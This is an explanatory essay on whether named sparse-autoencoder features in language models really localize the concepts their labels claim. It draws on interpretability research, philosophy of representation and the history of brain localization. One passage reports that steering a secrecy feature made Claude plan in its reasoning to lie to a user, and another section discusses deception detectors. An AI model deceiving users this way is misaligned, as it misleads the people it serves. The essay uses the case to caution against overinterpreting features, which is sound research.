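# Do named features in language models localize the concepts their labels claim?

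## What is a named feature, and who names it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers inside it. A language model such as Claude or GPT produces thousands of these numbers for every word it reads, and a person who looks at them directly learns almost nothing. Since 2023, many researchers have relied on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small second networks that rewrite the numbers using a very large dictionary of units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. A person, or more often another language model, reads the texts on which a feature is most active and gives it a short label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "deception".

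The best-known labels come from Anthropic. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model released in March 2024 and since replaced. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic announced that it had "identified how millions of concepts are represented inside Claude Sonnet", which presents the labels as a finding about where the model keeps its concepts. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reported 16 million features in GPT‑4 and described them more cautiously, as patterns of activity "that we hope are human interpretable". To judge between these descriptions, we need to know what a feature is and how it gets its name.

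### Neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the result. Every layer adds its output to a running total for that token, called the residual stream. Halfway through the model, the residual stream at "Bridge" in "Golden Gate Bridge" is the sum of what the earlier layers have computed at that position. The later layers use this total and add to it, and the model turns the final total into a prediction of the next token.

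A neuron is one of the intermediate numbers in a feed-forward part of a model, and it fires when its value is above zero. Neurons in language models rarely fire for only one recognizable concept, though some neurons in image-recognition networks do fire for one thing, such as a curve. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron that fires for several unrelated things polysemantic.

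The usual explanation is superposition. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore give each property of its input a separate direction and store many more properties than it has dimensions, as long as it can tolerate some interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks that had to represent five properties of varying importance in two dimensions. When the properties were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

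The pentagon shows why rarity matters. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a property present at strength 1 also gives a false reading of $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ along each neighbour, which a modest threshold can remove. But if two properties with one direction between them occur together, each reads only $1 + \cos 144° \approx 0.19$, while the absent property between them has the strongest reading, $0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62$. Superposition is useful only if such coincidences are uncommon, which is plausible for language, since almost no sentence mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

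A neuron is one axis of the activation space. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the axes supplied by the architecture need not match the directions learned in training. When they don't match, a direction runs across many neurons and each neuron takes part in many directions, which makes the neurons polysemantic.

Polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition, however. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample. Suppose a network has one on-off neuron and must handle four equally common situations, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one situation, the average prediction error (cross-entropy) is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the error falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours a polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of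 the field, makes the same point and adds that methods like the SAE can recover interpretable features even without superposition. Finding interpretable features is thus weak evidence about how the model stores information.

### The assumption about directions

Superposition presupposes that properties correspond to directions in the first place. This is the linear representation hypothesis. In symbols, a model's activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ is a weighted sum,

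$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i a_i \mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction for property $i$ and $a_i$ is the strength with which that property is present. Only this last step has to be linear. The model may do something very complicated to work out that a passage is about a bridge, and then record the result as a simple push in one direction.

It is unsettled how much of a model works this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every property a network uses has a linear direction, from a weak version, in which some do. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, two openly available language models, are known counterexamples to the strong version because they arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is so loose that hardly any result could refute it, and the survey found that a substantial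 share of the literature assumes it to justify tools such as SAEs. An SAE can describe activations only as sums of directions, so it will return directions whatever shape the model's own representation has.

Their survey also describes a case that bears on naming. Researchers trained a small GPT model on records of Othello games and then tried to read the state of the board from its activations with linear classifiers. Classifiers for black and white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while classifiers for "my" and "your" stones reached 99%. The activations did encode the board state, but in a direction that matched a different concept from the one a human observer would name first.

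### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes the model's activation vector on one token and computes a strength for each feature. The decoder tries to rebuild the vector from those strengths. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the encoder is

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

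Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the residual stream on the token, rescaled to a standard size, with $D$ dimensions. $\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot}$ is a row of learned weights, the pattern that the encoder looks for on behalf of feature $i$, and $b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ is a learned offset that works as a threshold. The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either silent or positive. The decoder is

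$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b}$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the rebuilt vector, $F$ is the number of features, $\mathbf{b}$ is a learned constant vector, and $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the decoder's column of weights for feature $i$, which gives the feature its direction in the model's activation space. Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss small:

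$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[R(\mathbf{x}) + \lambda\,P(\mathbf{x})\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ is an average over a large collection of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error, $R(\mathbf{x}) = \|\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}\|^2$, which is the squared distance between the rebuilt vector and the original. The bars denote a vector's length. The second term is the sparsity penalty, $P(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{v}_i\|$, which increases with feature activity, and $\lambda$ (5 in this work) sets how heavily it counts. The penalty includes the length of each decoder column because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking a feature's strength and lengthening its column to match.

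The SAE is trained to represent activations economically, without reference to words, concepts or the model's behaviour. People interpret the result afterwards, if they can. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental way composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They did find similar features in different models, which they took as a sign that features have some existence beyond any single model.

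Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On a typical token, fewer than 300 features fired. The SAEs' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. In a random sample of features from the smallest SAE, 82% did not correlate above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer, which suggests that most of these features did not simply duplicate individual neurons.

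Dictionary size also affects naming. The smallest SAE has one "San Francisco" feature where the largest has eleven narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting.

### From firing to label

After training, a feature has only a number. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is number 31,164,353 in the 34-million-feature dictionary. To find out what it might represent, the researchers ran the model over two public text collections, the Pile and Common Crawl, and collected the passages on which the feature fired most strongly. Essentially all of them referred to the bridge, which suggested the label.

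The researchers then checked the label by having Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same family, rate about a thousand passages on which the feature fired, from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the passage) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the highlighted text). Passages on which it fired strongly got high ratings. It also fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and tourist attractions. The researchers also tried the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In every language, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature. These checks make a good case for the label, but the bridge is a favourable example. Templeton and colleagues chose it because its interpretation was straightforward, and they had more trouble measuring the converse,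 whether a feature reliably fires whenever its concept appears.

Nobody can name millions of features by hand. In 2023 OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced the method that most later work adapts. It used GPT-4 to write and then score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Researchers soon applied the method to SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 is given five of the twenty text fragments that activate a feature most strongly, with the activation on each token rounded to a whole number from 0 to 10, and writes an explanation of when the feature activates. Using only that explanation, GPT-3.5 then guesses the activations on ten new fragments totaling 640 tokens, five that activate the feature strongly and five chosen at random. The label's score is the correlation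 between the guessed and actual activations.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) made the procedure cheap enough to run on whole dictionaries, with labelling estimated to cost 200 dollars per million features. They recorded a feature's activations over 10 million tokens and showed an explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked. One feature's excerpts included people forced to retreat and somebody wanting to circle back, and the explainer's label was about prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often a return or reversal.

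They score a label by how well another model can use it to judge where the feature fires. In *detection*, this scorer model reads the label and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in each excerpt. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the scorer decides whether they are the ones the feature fires on. A label can do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose a feature fires on the word "the" only in legal contracts, and its label is "the word 'the'". The label would do well at fuzzing, because it picks out the correct tokens, but badly at detection, because nearly every English text contains the word.

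The choice of excerpts also shapes the label. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer given only the top examples tends to write a specific label that misses much of what the feature responds to, while one given examples from every level of activation can write a label too broad to be informative. Recent work mixes the two approaches. The protocol in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) supplies up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. Two models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Mistral family, write labels and test each other's. A harder version of the test uses texts on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. Results on such tests vary a good deal.

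A language model usually names the features. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), Feldhus and Kopf list GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini Flash among the models used, and note that changing the prompt or the model can change the label. They also ask whether such models favour simple descriptions, such as names of cities, and miss relational ones, such as subject-verb agreement. At Anthropic, Claude models wrote most of the short descriptions in the published list of safety-related features, and staff wrote some by hand. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a philosophical paper, describes the fact that Claude was interpreting Claude as a complication.

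### What a label leaves out

A label made this way is a hypothesis about what the texts that activate a feature have in common, formed before anyone has tested what the feature does. The scoring model's instructions also concern the text. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reproduces a detection prompt that refers to "a certain feature of text" and gives "male pronouns" as an example. A perfect score would mean that the label sorts texts perfectly.

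OpenAI acknowledged that its original method explains a neuron's behaviour only as a function of the input and is "simply describing a correlation". Its example is a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might help the model capitalise the next word or add one to a count of sentences, and the same texts would activate it in either case. Paulo and colleagues report the reverse in Google's Gemma 2 9B, where one feature causes the model to write words related to reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature could in principle respond consistently to something and have no function.

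Researchers therefore also intervene. The standard interventions are steering, which adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs, and ablation, which takes the feature's contribution out. Let $\mathbf{d}_i$ be the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length 1, and let $a_i(\mathbf{x})$ be its activation, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ times the length of its decoder column. The simplest form of steering replaces $\mathbf{x}$ with

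$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\alpha$ is a strength that the experimenter picks. Templeton and colleagues instead clamped the feature to a fixed value $c$. They split the residual stream into the SAE's reconstruction and the remainder, changed one feature's activation in the reconstruction to $c$, and kept the remainder as it was. The result comes to

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \left(c - a_i(\mathbf{x})\right)\mathbf{d}_i$$

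Where the feature is silent, $a_i(\mathbf{x}) = 0$ and the two formulas agree, with $\alpha = c$. Ablation is the case $c = 0$:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - a_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

After the change, the later layers run as usual on $\mathbf{x}'$.

When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest recorded activation on every token, Claude 3 Sonnet answered a question about its physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". This is evidence for the label, because the researchers had based the label on texts where the feature was active and then intervened where it was inactive. But the activation was unnaturally high. They usually had to push features outside their observed range to get interesting behaviour, and at around a hundred times the maximum the model broke down and repeated a single token.

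Ablation measures what a feature contributes when the model runs normally. Scaling Monosemanticity tests this on a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, setting active features to zero one at a time and measuring how far the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" falls. The five features with the largest effect had labels for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. The paper describes the example as somewhat cherry-picked.

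Feature labels that name mental states or conduct are easier to overinterpret than labels that name objects, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The same dictionaries contain features for secrecy, manipulation and people "fooling, tricking, or deceiving others", and Templeton and colleagues warned readers against making too much of them. They distinguished between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying in the real world". A model needs to know about lies just to summarize a novel about a swindler, and a feature that fires on passages about deception is evidence only of that knowledge. Steering can provide evidence that a model is capable of lying. When experimenters clamped the secrecy feature to five times its maximum, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user, but because they induced this lie, it does not show that Claude lies without steering. Anthropic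 similarly said that having a feature that fires on gushing compliments does not mean that Claude will be sycophantic, "but merely that it could be".

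## What would it mean for a feature to be the seat of a concept?

Researchers use the word "feature" both for a component inside a model and for a property of the text, such as positive sentiment. Philosophers call the component a vehicle and the property its content, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that researchers should keep the two apart. An SAE feature is a possible vehicle, and its label is a guess about its content. The statement that a model has a "deception" feature could mean any of the claims below, and each can be true while the next one is false.

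| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The feature fires on text about deception. | Activations on a wide range of texts, with and without deception |
| The model uses the feature to represent deception. | Signs that later computation depends on the feature in a way that fits deception |
| Changing the feature changes behaviour that involves deception. | Steering and ablation, compared with similar changes to other features |
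| The model handles deception there and not elsewhere. | Ablation that removes this ability and spares others, plus a search for other places that work as well |
| The model is deceiving someone when the feature fires. | An account of what deceiving requires, and evidence that the model meets it on that occasion |

### Firing, use and control

A feature can fire on text about deception without the model using it to represent deception, because it is easy for one thing to carry information about another. Let $F$ be whether the feature fires on a passage and $D$ whether the passage involves deception. The information that $F$ carries about $D$ is

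$$I(F, D) = H(D) - H(D \mid F)$$

where $H(D)$ is the uncertainty (entropy) about whether the passage involves deception, and $H(D \mid F)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know whether the feature fired. The result is above zero whenever the two are correlated. A feature for courtroom vocabulary would carry information about deception, since many trials concern fraud, even if the model used it only to choose formal wording.

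Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, therefore adds three conditions to carrying information. An internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Someone finding their way uses only the information about the streets, so the map represents the streets and not the ink.

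A model can also contain information that it only partly uses. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) trained simple classifiers to read the intent behind a message from a model's activations just before it replied. The classifiers were right at least 90% of the time in four models, compared with 69% for a classifier that saw only the words. The models acted on the intent less reliably than they represented it.

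A model may use a feature and still behave the same when that feature is changed, because other features may carry the same information. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes an image classifier in which up to 37 units matched the concept "airplane". In follow-up work on such networks, removing units reduced performance on the affected class of images by only about 8% on average, although one class lost 50%. Freiesleben takes the small losses as evidence that the units do not represent the concepts, but we would also expect small losses if many units contribute to recognising the same class.

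Researchers have tested the step from control to location most directly. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated an experiment on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a small chat model with 1,024 attention heads (the separate units that make up its attention layers). Earlier researchers had picked the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Pushing those heads' activations in the "true" direction made the model more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads usually had no noticeable effect. This looks like good evidence that truthfulness is localized in the chosen heads.

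Wang and Veitch then replaced these simple pushes with edits trained to work as well as possible at each location. The trained edits at the chosen heads worked about as well as retraining the whole model, but trained edits at the random heads often did too. They next tried 24 randomly drawn heads, one at a time, and found five where a single edit was enough. None of the five had activations that separated true from false answers well. A trained edit can write a signal into a head that normally carries no such signal, so the experiment doesn't show where Alpaca ordinarily handles truth. It does show that a successful edit is very weak evidence of location. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already warned that an edit's success doesn't establish that the edit had to be made there, or that no other place would have been better.

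### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

To state what a localization claim requires, let $p(B)$ be the fraction of prompts in a set on which the model shows some behaviour $B$, such as lying to the user.

A feature is *necessary* for $B$ if, on prompts where the model normally shows $B$, ablating the feature brings $p(B)$ close to zero. It is *sufficient* if, on prompts where the model normally does not show $B$, steering with the feature brings $p(B)$ close to one. It is *specific* to $B$ if these interventions leave unrelated behaviours roughly unchanged. All three come in degrees, and a feature can have one without the others. A feature that marks the start of an answer might be necessary for lying, because the model has to answer in order to lie, but it would be just as necessary for telling the truth. In Alpaca, a trained edit to any one of the five single heads was sufficient for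 truthful answers, so there is no reason to call any one of them the location of truthfulness.

Saying that a model handles deception in one feature and nowhere else requires all three properties and also uniqueness, meaning that no other part would do as well. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers often claim uniqueness after testing only sufficiency. They sort claims into three levels: correlations, the average effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a particular case. A label's score is a correlation. Steering measures the effect of an intervention, and so identifies a direction that can control behaviour. Saying that the model represents honesty along that direction is a stronger claim, because it means that the model's own computation normally uses that direction. In a pilot review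 of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues judged that about half could be read as saying more than the method supported.

Whether a feature is necessary is a counterfactual question, because it concerns what the model would have done on the same prompt without the feature. This is easier to test in a language model than in a patient in a drug trial, since an experimenter can rerun the prompt with the feature removed. The answer still depends on what the experimenter holds fixed and what replaces the feature.

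### Representing a property and having it

Even if a "deception" feature passed every one of these tests, the model would not necessarily be deceiving someone whenever the feature fired, because representing a property is different from having it. Freiesleben uses "representation" in this scientific sense, in which the letter $m$ in Newton's law of gravity represents mass without having mass.

A system can also have a property without representing it. A stone in the sun is hot, but it does not represent heat. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) considers the natural explanation that a thermometer has the function of representing temperature and an ordinary stone does not. Because it has this function, a thermometer can be wrong, whereas the stone's warmth carries information about its surroundings but cannot be wrong about them. A model might deceive a user while no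 "deception" feature fires, just as a child who hides a broken vase may be thinking about the vase and the cupboard, not about deception.

On the standard philosophical definition that Williams and colleagues cite, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to form a false belief. An active concept is not an intention. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* makes this point with a model in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, which fits both the thought "kill humans" and the thought "don't kill humans". Even a complete thought doesn't determine the model's attitude toward it, since a model might represent a war as something that has happened or as something to bring about. A feature labelled with the single concept of deception therefore doesn't show what the model represents about deception or whether deceiving is its goal.

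### Freiesleben's two conditions

Freiesleben proposed two conditions for part of a network to represent a concept. The part must activate when the network processes instances of the concept, and removing or manipulating the part must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) adopted these conditions as a working standard for experiments on features in an open Llama model. It counts a feature as human-interpretable only if the feature reliably activates in response to a human concept in the input and manipulating the feature changes the corresponding concept in the output.

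A feature that meets both conditions fires on the concept, and changing it changes related behaviour. This is reasonable evidence that the model uses the feature to represent the concept, but it is not conclusive, because changing the feature can affect behaviour by a route the model does not normally take. The conditions also do not show that the concept is located in that feature, since several features could meet them for the same concept. Freiesleben ends with the stricter challenge of finding single units whose removal destroys the concept's role in prediction. Meeting it would show that the units are necessary for that role, but would not rule out that removing them also damages everything else.

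These criteria also leave open whether the model is in the state that the label names. In Freiesleben's example, part of a network represents addition if it activates each time the network adds and the network can no longer do familiar sums without it. The example makes this question easy to miss, because correctly working through an instance of addition is adding. An instance of deception in the input, however, is usually somebody else's lie, which a model can process without deceiving anyone.

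### The strong feature hypothesis

So far we have assumed that there is some feature to test. Lewis Smith questions this in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), which describes a view that combines two assumptions. The first is the strong linear representation hypothesis, that all or nearly all the properties a network uses have their own directions. The second is that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. If both were true, a large enough dictionary of labelled features would describe everything the model computes, and researchers could look for dangerous behaviour by going through the list. Smith suspected that few researchers would defend this view outright, but that many research plans depended on it.

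One of Smith's objections is that a direction might play a part in the model's computation without representing anything in the text. A computer program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter does not stand for anything in the program's input or output. A model may contain similar variables, which no one could name by reading the passages that activate them. A feature's meaning may also depend on where the model uses it. In small Pythia models, Smith found features that marked whether a noun was singular or plural in one grammatical task. Their strongest activations across the dataset suggested a narrower meaning, so a label based on those examples would have misdescribed what the features did in the task.

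More seriously, a model may handle a concept through a process that no single direction represents. Smith takes the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called such knowledge tacit. For example, a chess program might prefer one move to another because it searched many possible continuations and the first move came out better on average. A variable presumably records the decision, but there may be no component that represents the reasons for it, and the program's knowledge of why the move is better consists in the whole search.

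*A problem to solve before building a deception detector* (Angelou and Smith, 2025) applies this to deception. Strategic deception involves predicting what others will believe and acting on the prediction. A model might do this through many interacting parts, with no direction for deception. Looking for such a direction would then resemble a mistake the philosopher Gilbert Ryle described, in which a visitor sees all the parts of a campus and then asks where the university is. Angelou and Smith think this possibility should be taken seriously, but they do not claim that models work this way.

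In a later review of the original essay, Smith was more confident, and wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title. Smith emphasizes a regress in the review. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we have to ask how the feature understands the concept. The answer must lie in what the rest of the network does with the feature, so it is hard to see how the understanding could happen in the feature alone.

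### Why features might still be real units

The best reply drops the claim that a dictionary is a complete catalogue of a model's features, but still treats the features as real. Williams and colleagues observe that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without having to decide which is the true level of description. They consider a way of dividing up a network good if it helps people explain, predict and change what the network does. Two dictionaries could then divide the same model differently and both pick out real parts. This reply keeps the claim that a feature is a working part of the model, but gives up the claim that it is the only place the model represents the concept.

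Smith accepts much of the evidence for this more modest position. Researchers have found many directions that robustly influence behaviour, including one that controls whether a model refuses a request. There is also a theoretical reason to think that models have room for a great many. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that on the order of $k^2 \log m$ neurons are enough to store $m$ features that a linear readout can recover, where $k$ is the number of features active at once. With $k$ fixed, the number of recoverable features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons, as the number of nearly perpendicular directions does. The proof does not show that training fills this room with features of this kind.

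A real unit need not be a single direction either. It can be a circle, like the one for the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues moved a model's state around such a circle, and the output of its modular arithmetic changed as predicted. The circle therefore passed a causal test that has never been run on many labelled features.

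Localization can also be a matter of degree. One reader objected to Angelou and Smith, arguing that even if a mental state has no simple counterpart in the network, it would be worth knowing that one half of the model implements it and the other does not. Smith replied that some states may well have simple counterparts, as refusal seems to, but that it is a mistake to assume that every state must.

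## What have disputes over brain localization shown?

Neuroscientists have argued about claims like these for two centuries. They use similar evidence, namely that a part of the brain is active during some task, or that damage to it changes what a person can do. Some famous localization claims turned out to be about something narrower than their names suggest, while others have held up well.

### Phrenology and its critics

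Until the end of the eighteenth century, scientists thought the cerebral cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) was a single organ involved in everything from walking to solving equations, according to *A historical perspective on the neurobiology of speech and language*. Franz Joseph Gall proposed instead that each mental faculty had its own area. Phrenologists, who built on this idea, believed that a strong faculty enlarged its area and raised a bump on the skull. Gall listed 27 faculties, including pride and a talent for poetry. He often looked for people with a marked trait and felt their heads for a shared bump. This method collects cases that support a proposed location and tends to miss those that don't. A feature label has the same weakness if it rests only on the texts where the feature fires most strongly.

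In the 1820s the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of the brains of pigeons and other animals. Damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, disturbed their coordination. But as Flourens cut away more of the cerebral hemispheres, perception, memory and will seemed to fade together, which suggested that the hemispheres work as a whole. A century later the American psychologist Karl Lashley removed varying amounts of cortex from different parts of rats' brains and measured how well the rats learned mazes. He reached a similar view because their errors increased with the amount of cortex removed, while its location made little difference.

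Lashley's critics argued that a rat can find its way through a maze by sight, smell, touch and the feel of its own movements, so damage almost anywhere in the brain takes away some cues and leaves others. Maze learning would then look evenly spread even if each of those senses had its own area. Deceiving someone also draws on many abilities, so an experiment that finds deception spread across a language model might be detecting those abilities.

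### Broca's patients

Gall had placed language in the frontal lobes, and this guess lasted longer than the rest of phrenology. In 1861 the Paris surgeon Paul Broca tested it with a dying patient, Louis Victor Leborgne, who had lost his speech at 30 and spent 21 years in hospital, answering every question with the syllable "tan". After Leborgne died, Broca found damage on the surface of his left frontal lobe. A few months later he found damage in roughly the same place in Lelong, an 84-year-old who could say only five words. Broca concluded that articulate speech depends on the third frontal convolution, a fold low on the side of the frontal lobe. Neurologists widely accepted this within about fifteen years.

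Broca kept both brains whole for a museum, so Dronkers, Plaisant and colleagues were able to scan them with MRI for *Paul Broca's historic cases* (2007). Leborgne's damage ran deep into the hemisphere, destroying the insula, a region folded beneath the surface, and the whole length of the superior longitudinal fasciculus, a bundle of fibres connecting the front and back of the brain. Lelong's damage was smaller but also reached that bundle. Dronkers and colleagues point out that damage to Broca's area alone usually disturbs speech for only a few weeks, so it probably does not explain either man's lasting loss of speech.

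A cut connection can produce the same symptom as a destroyed centre. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* describes how researchers laid Leborgne's lesion over a map of the connections in 129 healthy adults. The lesion crossed tracts that link distant areas involved in producing language. His case therefore shows that speech depended on something in the damaged region, which may have been partly the connections passing through it.

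"Broca's area" has also changed meaning, and now usually refers to the back part of the convolution. Leborgne's worst damage was in front of that part, and Lelong's touched only the rear of it. Researchers have nevertheless treated activity in Broca's area as a sign that a task engages speech, a reverse inference that relies on a region whose borders have moved. Still, both lesions fall within the broad region Broca described, and the area does help to control articulation. *Broca's aphasiacs* (2009) concludes that the scans partly vindicated him.

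### Two patients and two tasks

If a patient loses one ability and keeps another, the lost ability may just have been harder. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one patient has trouble with task A but not task B, and another has trouble with B but not A. The standard example, according to *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, is that damage in Broca's area impairs speaking while damage in Wernicke's area, further back, impairs understanding.

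*Wernicke’s functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* discusses 30 patients with damage to the arcuate fasciculus, a language pathway within the fibre bundle that was damaged in Leborgne and Lelong. Two of them scored as follows:

| | Naming pictures | Repeating words |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 95% | 60% |
| Patient 5 | 28% | 100% |

If both tasks drew on a single capacity, and having more of it never made anyone worse at either task, then patient 1, who names pictures better than patient 5, would have more of that capacity. Patient 1 would then repeat words at least as well as patient 5. But patient 5 repeats words better, so the patients must differ in at least two ways.

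Those two things may be modules, meaning self-contained parts that each perform one function. Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, argues that this conclusion is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on what the other explanations are. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, offered another explanation using an artificial neural network that mapped written words to their meanings. Damage to some connections mainly impaired its reading of abstract words and damage to others mainly impaired its reading of concrete words, although the network had no separate part for either kind. Even random damage to one pathway could produce either pattern.

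The 30 patients do not fit a simple two-module account either. Their naming and repetition scores correlated at 0.73, which is hard to explain if the tasks use separate routes. Anyone who looks only at the two most contrasting patients will see the tasks separate but miss this correlation. Researchers could make the same mistake with a language model by picking two features whose ablation has opposite effects on two tasks.

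### The face area

Functional MRI let researchers look for specialized regions in healthy people. It tracks blood oxygen, which rises with neural activity, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. In *The fusiform face area*, Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997) found that part of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, was more active for faces than for objects in 12 of 15 people. They described this region as a module specialized for face perception.

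Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001), in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, looked at the whole pattern of activity instead of its peaks. Six people viewed faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled images. The researchers split each person's scans into two halves and compared the patterns across voxels. If $r$ is the correlation between two patterns and the subscripts mark the halves, the method correctly tells chairs from shoes when

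$$r(\text{chairs}_1, \text{chairs}_2) > r(\text{chairs}_1, \text{shoes}_2)$$

The researchers identified the correct category from the patterns in 96% of comparisons, whereas guessing would succeed in half. Their accuracy was still 94% after they excluded every voxel that responded most strongly to either of the two categories, and 83% when they used only the small region that responded most to faces. Information about faces is therefore available outside the face area, which also carries information about other objects.

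These figures show what an observer can read from the cortex, which may be more than the brain uses. In *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, Cowell and Cottrell trained a single network on similar photographs, and its activations reproduced both Haxby's result and a later one from Kanwisher's group that had seemed to contradict it. If one system can produce both results, neither establishes how the brain divides the work.

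Researchers also dispute whether "face" is the right label. Isabel Gauthier proposed that the region handles expert recognition of similar-looking individuals, and that it responds to faces because nearly everyone is expert at recognizing them. The original experiment could not have separated the two hypotheses, because both predict a strong response to faces. With Michael Tarr, Gauthier created Greebles, imaginary creatures with families and individual names, and trained people to tell them apart. After training, the face area responded to Greebles too. Critics who trained eight people themselves replied that Greebles look like faces. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023, *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles*) then compared two training routines in 16 people. After training, the response to Greebles increased only in the group that followed the original routine. This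 favours the expertise account, though eight people per group is a small sample.

Electrical stimulation tests what the region does. In *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, Schrouff, Raccah and colleagues (2020) stimulated 52 fusiform sites in people with epilepsy who had electrodes placed on their brains before surgery. The patients looked at a face during stimulation, and the table gives the number of sites where the face then appeared distorted.

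| | Back of the fusiform gyrus | Further forward |
|---|---|---|
| Face-selective sites | 6 of 17 | 0 of 7 |
| Other sites | 3 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

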